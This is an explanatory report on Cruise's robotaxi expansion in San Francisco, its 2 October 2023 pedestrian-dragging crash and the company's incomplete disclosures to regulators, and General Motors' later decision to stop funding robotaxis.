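The fire department had filed nearly 60 reports of interference by driverless cars since April 2022. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that most of the first 55 came in the few months before the vote, as the fleets grew. Jeanine Nicholson, the fire chief, said the cars were "not ready for prime time".

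Cruise's own numbers support the city's concern about stalled cars. It told the Commission that staff had to retrieve 177 cars between January and 18 July 2023, almost one a day, while Waymo reported 58 retrievals up to the end of June. Cruise said each case took an average of 14 minutes to resolve, but did not say from what point it measured the time. If retrievals had grown in proportion to the night fleet, 5,000 cars would have needed about 15 a day.

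The city's counts depend on who chose to complain, often combine Cruise and Waymo, and do not show how often human drivers block buses or fire engines. But the city could not produce much better figures, because no regulator required the companies to report these incidents and the companies redacted much of the data they did file.

### The case for letting Cruise expand

Cruise argued that waiting was also dangerous, because nearly 46,000 people died in American road crashes in 2022. It cited a RAND estimate that cars only 10% safer than the average driver could prevent 600,000 deaths over 35 years. This is a good argument for not demanding perfection, but it depends on the cars being safer than human drivers, and nobody had yet shown that Cruise's were.

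Disabled people had a more immediate reason to support the service. Blind people cannot drive, and a robotaxi lets them travel privately without relying on another person. The National Federation of the Blind, the American Council of the Blind and the United Spinal Association were among 39 groups and individuals who wrote to the Commission in favour of Cruise's application. Business associations, neighbourhood groups and a state legislator also supported it. Cruise had listed the three disability groups as partners, so they were not entirely independent, but their members stood to benefit directly.

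Disabled people and their advocates did not all agree. In Cruise (2021), the company replied to a protest by Disability Rights California against Cruise's first application, and the Mayor's Office on Disability joined the city's protest in 2023. The Commission also noted that some passengers can find it hard to reach cars that stop more than 18 inches from the kerb.

### Three votes to one

On 10 August 2023 the Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any time of day. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), a law firm's summary, both could already give free driverless rides across the city at all hours, so a vote against Cruise would have left its cars on the streets. The city objected because fares gave the companies a reason to add many more cars. Two weeks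 earlier, Vogt had told investors that Cruise would operate at "several times this scale" within six months.

The Commission's rules gave it little reason to refuse Cruise's application. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) explains that staff had to check whether Cruise's passenger safety plan was complete and reasonable. The rules set no minimum standard for how well the cars performed in traffic. The Commission left that judgement to the DMV, which had approved the larger operating domain in December 2022. The Commission also declined to limit the size of the fleet.

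San Francisco replied that state law made the Commission responsible for public safety too, and that the Commission could allow less than the DMV had approved, but not more. The objection was reasonable, since the Commission itself wrote that passenger safety and public safety depend on each other. Cruise had argued that the city could deal with bad driving by enforcing traffic law, but police could not cite a driverless car for most moving violations because the procedure required a driver to sign a notice.

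The Commission also treated weak evidence unevenly. The city had calculated that Cruise's cars were involved in injury crashes much more often than average drivers, but the Commission rejected this, partly because it considered 790,000 miles too few. Yet it was "encouraged" by Cruise's record of five collisions and no injuries under its paid permit, which covered even fewer miles. Chen and Shladover later counted 17 crashes under that permit, two of them with injuries, though their count may run to a later date. The city's transport agency, the SFMTA, had already objected in its comments on the draft that the favourable finding "lacks foundation".

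John Reynolds, who voted for the expansion, acknowledged in CPUC (2023), the announcement of the decision, that "we do not yet have the data to judge AVs" against human drivers. Genevieve Shiroma saw the same lack of data as a reason to vote against the expansion, and wanted the Commission to deal with the interference first. The Commission could have done so with little effect on Cruise's testing, because the free service would have continued to produce data while Cruise waited to charge for more rides.

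### Half the fleet

The ten cars stalled in North Beach the day after the vote. On 16 August the city asked the Commission to suspend its decision. The following night, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine that was on its way to an emergency, and the passenger went to hospital.

On 18 August, eight days after the Commission had declined to limit the fleet, the DMV asked Cruise to halve it while the agency investigated recent incidents. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars in San Francisco by day and 150 at night. The night limit was 3% of the 5,000 cars Cruise had spoken of a year earlier. Cruise was still under these limits on 2 October, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

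## What happened in the crash of 2 October 2023, and why did it cost Cruise its permit?

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing at 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her in front of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because of what the car had done and partly because Cruise had not told the agency about the dragging.

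The fullest evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and released in January 2024, both included in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash, though Cruise blacked out parts of Exponent's report as confidential. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people to establish what Cruise had told officials. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their evidence into one timeline and emphasizes faults that neither firm had stressed.

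### Nineteen seconds

The two cars had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the lane nearer the kerb. Soon after the light turned green, the woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

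| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | The light turns green | 0 mph |
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
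| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands the brakes | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 mph |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 mph |

Exponent calculated that the car would have stopped in time if it had braked the instant she landed, when it was 21.5 feet from the point of impact. The software took another half a second to brake, which left time to slow the car by only 0.5 mph. These findings don't support Cruise's statement, made when it released the reports, that its car "unavoidably struck her".

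Most human drivers would probably have hit her too. To stop in time, a driver would have had to brake within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan hitting her, and Exponent estimates that people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Computers should be quicker. Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if its software had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car was more than 70 feet away at that point and needed less than a third of that distance to stop.

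Koopman also criticises the car for more than doubling its speed earlier, while the woman was in its lane. The software predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but speeding up left the car less able to respond to a surprise. Koopman argues that the car may have broken a California law that requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing. The legal case is debatable, because the law also lets drivers take "any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian, but Koopman's point about safe driving is sound.

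### Why the car moved again

Exponent found no broken sensor or computer and no software malfunction that could have contributed to the crash. The car behaved as Cruise had designed it to, but the design could not handle what happened.

The software was tracking the woman and the Nissan, and nearly two seconds before they collided, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other. After the collision, the Cruise car held its speed for about a second and then began to accelerate gently, with the woman still on the Nissan.

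The software then lost track of her. It identified her only intermittently as she tumbled over the Nissan, and last recognised her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead. Koopman credits Cruise for this, since the software treated an unidentified object as a possible person.

The most harmful error came at the moment of impact. The software used its last lidar estimate of the pedestrian's position to work out which part of the car had hit her. She was so low and so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. It detected only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. Cruise had programmed a milder response to side collisions than to frontal ones. The car would pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying put.

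The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the position as a place to stop.

The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. A camera on its left side could see the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. A wheel spun as her body resisted the movement. About four seconds after the car set off, the software registered the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault and stopped the car, still without detecting her. If it hadn't registered the fault, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

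### Why remote staff could not stop it

Remote assistance workers in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. Cruise had not programmed it to wait for them. Koopman argues that after a collision that may involve a person, a car should not move until somebody has checked the scene. Waiting for the remote staff would not have blocked the street for long. By Cruise's account, they usually answered within three seconds, though they would have needed longer to understand what had happened.

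Koopman (2024) suggests in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that Cruise may have wanted its cars to clear the lane quickly because the city had complained so often about stalled ones. The published parts of the reports do not explain the choice.

According to Fortune (2024), it remains unclear what the remote workers saw. In notes from an internal interview, one recalled the pedestrian landing on the bonnet and said "you could see and hear the bumps". Another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Cruise did not begin interviewing its remote workers until 10 October. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two only after the job cuts in December. One then declined an interview, and the other did not respond.

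Cruise's staff also responded poorly in other ways that night. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, though a bystander did within two minutes. Cruise first classed the crash as a minor collision and took two hours to raise it to the most serious level. Staff had a written plan for such events, but one employee said they abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive".

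### What Cruise knew by morning

Contractors reached the scene within 15 minutes. One saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took more than 100 photos and videos. These were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. The car's full 45-second video, which shows the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody at Cruise received a notification until 6:28.

Meanwhile, executives were focused on the news coverage, and one wrote that the company was "under siege". Early stories blamed the Cruise car alone, and the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second clip that proved the stories wrong, so it had good reason to correct the record, but it kept giving the same account after learning that it was incomplete.

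At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in a 77-member online channel that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting that covered the dragging, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. They considered correcting Cruise's public statement and decided not to.

Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately". They also showed reporters a clip that left out the dragging. On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked Cruise whether its car had dragged the woman, and the company chose not to respond. The next day Forbes published what appears to be the first public report of the dragging.

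Around lunchtime on 3 October, engineers asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that Cruise's overall safety record did not justify grounding it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

### What Cruise told officials

Cruise planned to play the full video to officials and then answer their questions. Its staff did not intend to raise the dragging themselves.

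| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, morning | The full video, over a poor connection | Nothing |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | A video that failed before the dragging | Nothing |
| California DMV, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | Nothing |
| Public Utilities Commission, by phone, about 12:30 p.m. | No video | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times | Confirmed it when they asked |
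| Reporters, all day | A clip without the dragging | Told them the car had stopped at once |

Before the meeting with NHTSA, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. Staff prepared an answer in case someone asked about it. At the meeting, Wood tried to play the video from a home computer, but the video kept freezing. At least two participants remembered Wood pausing it at the collision to take questions and never restarting it. Wood also told the officials that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath, probably referring to the rescue. Nobody pointed out that the car had already dragged the pedestrian.

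Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. Less than an hour later, it filed a written report that omitted the dragging, although NHTSA required a description of "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal wrote the report and said afterwards that nobody had told him about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel criticised Cruise's lawyers for leaving him with little oversight. Koopman points out that the deputy general counsel and the communications director both approved a draft. Cruise filed a second report on 10 October, stating that there were no updates. It did not describe the dragging until 3 November, after GM had pressed it to do so.

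Cruise and the Public Utilities Commission disagree about whether a Cruise employee offered to show the video during their phone call. The employee said he did, and internal messages from before the dispute support him, but the Commission's analyst swore that he did not. When Cruise answered the Commission's written questions on 19 October, it enclosed the full video and described the car pulling out of its lane, but did not write that the car had dragged anyone.

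The dispute with the DMV is more serious. The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the footage it saw on 3 October ended before the car moved again, and that it learned of the movement only from another government agency. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting recalled playing the full video, with interruptions, but one agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer but could not determine whether the full video had been played.

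Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood had probably played, or tried to play, the full video, and that the officials might well have missed the end of it. The firm did not interview anyone from the DMV, so this conclusion rests largely on the memories of Cruise staff. Quinn Emanuel also thought this question did not matter, because Cruise indisputably never told the DMV about the dragging. One employee recalled hearing that a colleague who was at the meeting had said afterwards, "we dodged a bullet".

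On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for footage from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it a video from six cameras, without the low front views that showed the impact and the pullover most clearly. DMV officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day. On 16 October one of the officials told Cruise that it had misled them.

### The grounds for suspension

On 24 October the California DMV suspended the permit under which Cruise ran its service and its permit to test without a driver. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date, and Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

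In its order on Cruise's service, the California DMV first cited the cars' performance, which it judged unsafe for public operation. It pointed to the attempt to pull over after the first stop. In its order on driverless testing, the DMV also relied on the meeting of 3 October. It wrote that Cruise, by leaving out the pullover, had hindered the DMV's ability to evaluate the cars and had put the public at risk.

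To get its permits back, Cruise had to give the DMV an analysis of the crash and proof that any changes worked. It also had to explain in detail why it had not shared all its data at the start.

### The consequences, in order

- **16 October 2023:** NHTSA opens an investigation into whether Cruise's cars take enough care around pedestrians, covering this crash and three other incidents.
- **24 October:** The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits.
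- **By 27 October:** Cruise halts driverless operations in every city, to "earn public trust", as Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*.
- **2 November:** Cruise files a recall of 950 driving systems, with a software update that would have kept the car still after the collision.
- **November:** Vogt resigns.
- **14 December:** Cruise cuts 24% of its workforce. By late January, 11 employees involved directly or indirectly in briefing regulators have left.
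- **May 2024:** News reports put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at between $8 million and $12 million, according to Koopman.
- **June 2024:** Cruise settles with the Public Utilities Commission for $112,500.
- **September 2024:** NHTSA fines Cruise $1.5 million for not fully reporting the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.
- **November 2024:** Cruise admits filing a false report with NHTSA and agrees to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

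The Commission could have imposed a much larger fine, possibly totaling $1.5 million, according to *GM's Mary Barra set on 'righting the ship' at Cruise* (Liedtke, 2023). Cruise first offered $75,000. GM also faced inquiries by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (Fortune, 2024).

The three government penalties add up to about $2.1 million, less than half a day of the roughly $2 billion a year GM had been investing in Cruise. The halt cost far more, because it ended Cruise's driverless service while GM kept funding the company.

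The November 2024 settlement was a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company meets conditions. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise had to cooperate with government investigations, run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually for three years. If it broke the agreement, prosecutors could take the charge to court.

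### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. Its best argument is that Cruise gave the full video to NHTSA and showed it to city officials on the same day, and that anyone trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would have expected those agencies to talk to one another.

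That argument is more convincing for the meetings than for the written reports. In the federal settlement, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with a finding of mere bad judgement, although companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, and the prosecutors did not dispute that technical problems had spoiled the video at the NHTSA meeting. Cruise's dealings with the press are even harder to excuse, because its leaders knew about the dragging and let staff keep saying that the car had stopped immediately.

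Dan Luu, a software engineer who summarised the report, argues that such behaviour is normal at technology companies and that Cruise was probably more open than most. This helps explain how so many people could know about the dragging without anyone making sure the regulators did, but it is a poor defence for a company whose cars could kill people.

### Candour or safety?

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", which implies that Cruise could have kept its permits by being open. Koopman accepts that poor disclosure was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down. The timing supports this view. The DMV had the full video on 13 October but let the cars run for another 11 days, a long time if it considered the driving alone an immediate danger.

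Cruise would probably have faced new limits on its cars even if it had disclosed everything on 3 October. The DMV would still have learned that a robotaxi could run over a person, fail to detect her and drive off with her underneath, and it had already halved the fleet in August over less serious incidents. An NHTSA official also told Cruise on 13 October that many at the agency were concerned the car "didn't stay stopped". Cruise's lack of candour probably made the response harsher and its return to service much slower.

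Koopman disagrees with Quinn Emanuel mainly about what Cruise needed to fix. Better briefings would not have stopped the next car from making the same mistake. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical", but it is foreseeable that one car will sometimes knock a pedestrian into the path of another. Engineers can prepare for this without predicting where the person will land. They can program the car to slow down whenever a collision looks likely nearby, and to stay still after hitting something that might be a person.

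Koopman also thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A safety driver would very probably have prevented the dragging, since anyone in the car would have felt the impact. But the same is true of every driverless service, so one crash cannot show when a company is ready to operate without them. Cruise's decision to keep the fleet running on 3 October is stronger evidence of weak safety management. Its leaders knew by then that the car had dragged someone, and their engineers had raised the option of stopping the fleet.

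Of the two official reports, Quinn Emanuel's did not assess the safety of Cruise's cars or operations, and Exponent's did not review the company's overall safety systems or culture. Koopman had to rely on their redacted findings. It is therefore unclear whether Cruise had considered this hazard and accepted it or had never thought of it.

The recall dealt with only part of the problem. Cruise described the defect as the car's attempt to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. That description did not cover the half-second delay in braking or the failure to foresee a collision in the next lane.

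## Why did General Motors stop funding robotaxis, and what did it keep?

On 10 December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. The decision came as a surprise. Mathews (2024) reported in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* that GM's executives had said for more than a year that the cars would soon be back on the streets. Cruise had restarted testing, hired a new chief executive and signed a deal with Uber.

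### The restart of 2024

After the crash of October 2023, Cruise took all its cars off the road, even those with a person driving. It resumed in April 2024 with staff driving cars around Phoenix to update its maps. In May it let the software drive there with safety drivers aboard, and it then moved on to Dallas and Houston. In September it announced a return to the San Francisco Bay Area, but only to Sunnyvale and Mountain View, with at most five self-driving cars.

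GM paid for the restart. In June, according to the company, it lent Cruise $0.9 billion through a note it could convert into shares. Paul Jacobson, GM's finance chief, described the loan as temporary funding while the company looked for partners and outside money. Later that month Cruise named Marc Whitten, one of the engineers who created Microsoft's Xbox, as its chief executive. In August Cruise agreed with Uber to offer rides in its Bolts through Uber's app from 2025.

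The Uber deal would have given Cruise access to passengers, which GM lacked when it made its plan in 2017. But Cruise still had to show that its cars could drive without anyone at the wheel. In December 2024 it was carrying no paying passengers, and in California it could test only with safety drivers, as it had before October 2020.

Cruise was also running out of money. Its operations used $2.2 billion of cash in 2024, and it had $0.3 billion left at the end of the year. At that rate, GM's note from June covered about five months, and the remaining cash would have lasted about seven weeks. GM had to pay for another year or stop, and could not wait to see how the restart went.

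### What GM announced

GM (2024) said it stopped funding robotaxis because building up the business would take "considerable time and resources" and the market had become more competitive. It planned to combine Cruise's engineers with its own to develop driver assistance for private cars and, eventually, fully self-driving private cars. The starting point was Super Cruise, its hands-off highway system, which GM offered on more than 20 models. Drivers were using it for over 10 million miles a month.

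On a call with analysts, Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, cited the "time and expense" of expanding a robotaxi service and said that running a taxi fleet was not GM's core business. In 2017, GM had told investors that robotaxis could become bigger than its existing business.

GM owned about 90% of Cruise at the time and raised its stake to about 97% by the end of the month. It spent only about $0.1 billion in 2024 buying shares from outside shareholders. If that bought the extra 7%, the price valued the whole company at roughly $1 billion to $2 billion, down from the $30 billion at which investors had valued it in January 2021. The sellers had little bargaining power because GM had just cut off Cruise's funding. Microsoft, one of the 2021 investors, said it would write off about $800 million.

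### Cruise's finances by year

The table begins in 2017, the first full year GM owned Cruise. GM's "adjusted" loss leaves out costs it considers unusual, so those have their own column. Amounts are in millions of dollars. The cash figures start in 2020 and are rounded.

| Year | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Special charges | Cash used in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0 | 613 | – | – |
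| 2018 | 0 | 728 | – | – |
| 2019 | 100 | 1,004 | – | – |
| 2020 | 103 | 887 | – | 800 |
| 2021 | 106 | 1,196 | – | 1,200 |
| 2022 | 102 | 1,890 | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| 2023 | 102 | 2,695 | 478 | 1,900 |
| 2024 | 257 | 1,701 | 1,107 | 2,200 |
| 2025 | 1 | 273 | – | 347 (closure costs only) |

GM says the special charge for 2022 came from the change to employees' share awards after SoftBank left. The charges for 2023 and 2024 cover the halt after the crash, the cancellation of the Origin shuttle and the end of the robotaxi programme. All three charges count only GM's share. Including other shareholders' part, they were $529 million in 2022, $631 million in 2023 and $522 million in 2024.

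Very little of Cruise's revenue can have come from passengers. It reached $100 million in 2019, almost three years before Cruise first charged for a driverless ride, and did not rise when fares began. It peaked in 2024, when Cruise had no taxi service. In its group accounts, GM moved most of this revenue from sales to non-operating income. The most likely source of the money is Honda, which had agreed in 2018 to pay Cruise an annual fee.

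GM had told investors that Cruise would bring in $1 billion a year by 2025, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. Cruise's revenue that year was $1 million. GM had closed the service by then, but Cruise had not been close to the target before the crash either. Its cars drove about five million driverless miles in total, so even if Cruise had charged $5 for every mile, including empty miles and free rides, it would have collected about $25 million.

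### Where does "more than $10 billion" come from?

Cruise's adjusted losses from 2017 to 2024 add up to $10.7 billion, consistent with the usual descriptions of GM's spending. Special charges bring the total to about $13.4 billion. These totals don't show exactly how much GM itself spent, because outside investors paid for some of Cruise's work and some of the charges were write-downs of equipment GM had already bought.

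GM's own outlay can be estimated from its purchases and investments:

- $0.6 billion for the company in 2016, about half of it in GM shares
- about $0.6 billion to cover Cruise's loss in 2017, when GM was the only owner
- $1.1 billion in 2018
- $0.7 billion in 2019
- $1.0 billion in 2021
- $4.5 billion in 2022, of which $2.1 billion went to SoftBank for its stake
- $0.5 billion in 2023
- $1.4 billion in 2024, including the shares it bought from other investors

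These come to about $10.4 billion. The two totals are close partly by coincidence, since SoftBank's $2.1 billion never reached Cruise.

"More than $10 billion" is accurate, but the true figure is probably nearer $12 billion. At the end of 2024, Cruise had put off paying GM $1.3 billion for engineering, equipment and restructuring costs that GM had covered. It also owed GM's finance arm $0.4 billion for cars.

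### How much did stopping save?

GM expected to cut its spending by more than $1 billion a year after restructuring Cruise, which it planned to finish in the first half of 2025. EVMagz's *General Motors Delivers Positive 2025 Profit Outlook Amid Strong 2024 Results* reported that GM's 2025 forecast included a benefit of only $0.5 billion, which is about what a saving of $1 billion a year would produce in 2025 if it started mid-year.

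Cruise's adjusted loss then fell by $1.4 billion in 2025. That overstates the saving, because GM moved the continuing work on private cars into its North American division and no longer counts that cost as Cruise's. Engineering spending across the whole company is a better guide. It fell by $0.9 billion, which GM attributes mainly to winding down the robotaxis. By that measure, GM beat its forecast for the first year and came close to the full saving.

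GM also paid $347 million in 2025 to close the business, which brought the cash cost of all the restructuring since October 2023 to $633 million. It finished the work by the end of 2025. Engineering savings alone covered the cost of closing within the first year.

### Did the crash end Cruise?

Cruise was expanding quickly until the crash in October 2023. Because of the crash, it lost its California permits, its leaders and about a quarter of its staff. GM cut its spending on Cruise. For 14 months Cruise had no driverless service to attract customers or new investors, and it had to win back the trust of officials it had misled. Without the crash, GM would have had much less reason to reconsider its investment in late 2023.

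The timing of the decision fits this explanation less well. By November 2024, Cruise had settled with its Californian and federal regulators and with federal prosecutors. GM stopped funding robotaxis a few weeks later, when the legal risk was shrinking. Cruise could also have resumed service in Texas or Arizona without getting its Californian permits back.

Cruise was also losing money before the crash. It lost $732 million in the third quarter of 2023, which ended two days earlier. At that rate, it would lose almost $3 billion a year. The strongest evidence that the crash led GM to stop funding robotaxis would be an internal plan from that summer in which GM agreed to cover such losses for several more years, but GM has not published one.

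### The cost of growing

GM said it stopped funding robotaxis because they would take too much money for too long. Mathews attributes part of that cost to the many people a driverless service still employs. Richard Bishop, a consultant who follows the industry, told her that Cruise could have built a large fleet and brought in revenue, but that a profit big enough to matter to GM was "way out there with a lot of uncertainty".

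GM's investment rules made that a serious obstacle. The company aims to earn at least 20% a year on the capital it invests, so another $2 billion for Cruise would have had to add $400 million to its annual profit. Even at the 20% to 30% margins GM projected in 2017, that would have required $1.3 billion to $2 billion in new annual revenue. Each further year of spending at that level would have required the same increase again.

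The case for stopping depended on how much more GM would have to spend and what it would get back. Commentators often cite the $10 billion GM had already spent as a reason, but that money was gone whatever GM decided. Waymo's experience suggests that GM would have had to spend a lot more. CBT News reported that Waymo raised $16 billion in a single round in February 2026, more than GM had put into Cruise in almost nine years.

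GM sought outside investment in 2024, but no new investor had come forward by December. This fits the view that the business was too expensive for its likely return, but the crash could also have scared investors away. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing which investors GM approached and what terms they offered.

### Waymo's lead

GM must have been thinking mainly of Waymo when it described the market as increasingly competitive. Mathews writes that Cruise had only one major competitor in December 2024. Waymo was already operating in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles and had announced plans for Miami, Austin and Atlanta. Cruise had run driverless cars in four of those six cities before the crash, so it would have returned to find Waymo already operating there or planning to.

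A company that enters the market second has to persuade passengers to switch, and may have to charge less while its costs are still high. The leader also gains experience with every trip. GM therefore had good reason to expect lower returns than it did in 2021, when the two companies looked much closer.

But the market is still open to companies behind the leader. The deal with Uber would have spared Cruise from having to find its own passengers. Tesla, Zoox and Motional have all started charging for driverless rides since GM left, though on a small scale, and none has shown it can make money that way. If they become profitable in cities where Waymo also operates, GM's argument about competition will look weaker.

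### Could GM afford it?

GM had the money to keep funding Cruise. Its car business generated $23.9 billion of cash from operations in 2024, and the $1.3 billion GM put into Cruise was about 5% of that. In 2023 and 2024, GM spent $18.2 billion buying back its own shares, considerably more than it had spent on Cruise since 2016. The largest buyback, for $10 billion, came in November 2023, the month after Cruise grounded its fleet. GM's board approved another $6 billion in June 2024, the same month GM lent Cruise $0.9 billion.

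So GM stopped funding robotaxis because it preferred to give cash to shareholders now rather than spend it on a business that might pay them much later, not because it ran short of cash. That preference is understandable, because GM was worth about $57 billion, a year of Cruise's cash use was almost 4% of that, and many shareholders had bought a business that sells pickup trucks. Directors have a duty to shareholders, but American law gives them wide discretion over long-term investments and would have allowed GM to continue.

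GM needed more cash in 2025, when it took $7.9 billion of charges for cutting back its plans for electric cars and tariffs cost it $3.1 billion. These expenses make the decision look prudent in hindsight, but they can't explain it because GM had already made it. Board papers from 2024 would be better evidence if they showed that GM had compared Cruise with particular projects that needed the same money.

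### Was it a mistake?

After the announcement, Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and former chief executive, wrote on X that GM were "a bunch of dummies". He had an obvious interest in blaming GM, and he was in charge when Cruise expanded too fast and misled its regulators. Still, there is a reasonable case that GM managed its investment badly.

GM bought SoftBank's stake in Cruise for $2.1 billion in 2022 and committed a factory to the Origin before it had permission to put the vehicle into service. It also set revenue targets that encouraged Cruise to grow quickly. GM funded nine years of development and a year of work to fix Cruise's problems, then stopped before it knew whether the fixes had worked. The Road to Autonomy, an industry newsletter, describes GM's record as a frustrating pattern of "buying, starting, stopping, and restarting".

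Hyundai's experience with Motional is the best evidence that GM could have shrunk Cruise instead of ending its robotaxi funding. In 2024 Hyundai spent almost $1 billion to keep a smaller Motional running, about as much as GM lent Cruise that June, and Motional launched its driverless service in December 2026. But Motional has only a handful of cars in service, so Hyundai has so far paid only for a chance at a robotaxi business.

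Whether GM was wrong to stop funding robotaxis depends on how good Cruise's cars were in 2024. Data from the supervised testing in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston, including how often the safety drivers prevented a collision, would help answer that. If the cars were close to Waymo's standard, GM gave up an asset that few companies had. If they still had the faults that Cruise's former employees described, more money might only have led to another delay.

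Cost is the best explanation on the public evidence, since it fits what GM said, the size of the losses and when Cruise's cash ran low. The crash matters mostly because it made the cost harder to bear, as Cruise lost its fares and its chance of outside investment while Waymo kept growing.

### Half the staff and most of the software

In February 2025 GM completed its purchase of Cruise and laid off about half of the remaining employees. Whitten and several other senior executives left. GM kept mainly engineers, who joined its Super Cruise teams.

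In its 2024 results, GM reported a $0.5 billion charge for ending the robotaxi programme (GM, 2025). According to GM's *Goodwill and Intangible Assets* (2026), the company wrote off $142 million of Cruise's technology and intellectual property in 2024 but still valued Cruise's goodwill and other intangible assets at $570 million at the end of that year. Accounting values are a poor guide to whether software is useful, but these show that GM expected to use some of it.

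General Motors said in October 2025 that its new system for private cars would draw on Cruise's simulation software and on AI models trained on Cruise's five million driverless miles. These should help most with unusual events, such as a vehicle cutting in suddenly. They will help less with ordinary highway driving, because Cruise drove most of those miles on city streets at low speed. Drivers using Super Cruise cover more than five million miles in a single month, but they must watch the road, so General Motors can't tell from those miles how the system would perform without them.

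On 6 August 2025 Sterling Anderson, GM's new head of product, told employees that the company would try to rehire people who had worked at Cruise, CBT News reported. Anderson had run Tesla's Autopilot programme and co-founded the self-driving truck company Aurora. GM was also collecting data using human-driven cars with lidar. Trying to rehire engineers six months after such deep cuts suggests GM had cut further than its new plan required, although the plan also changed when Anderson arrived.

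### One date, 2028

GM has set a date for only one of its plans since it closed the robotaxi programme:

| Plan | Announced | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes-off driving on mapped highways in the Cadillac Escalade IQ | October 2025 | 2028 |
| The same in pickup trucks and other large SUVs | October 2026 | None |
| Eyes-off driving on other kinds of road | October 2026 | None |
| Private cars that can drive with nobody at the wheel | December 2024 | None |
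| Private cars able to work as robotaxis | June 2026 | None |

Unlike Super Cruise, eyes-off driving lets the person in the driver's seat look away from the road under set conditions. It counts as Level 3 if that person must take over when the car signals them to. EVXL's *GM Announces Eyes-Off Driving For Cadillac Escalade IQ In 2028* (2025) called the plan GM's most ambitious claim yet about autonomous driving. The plan is ambitious, but much less so than GM's 2017 promise of driverless fleets in the hardest city traffic within two years.

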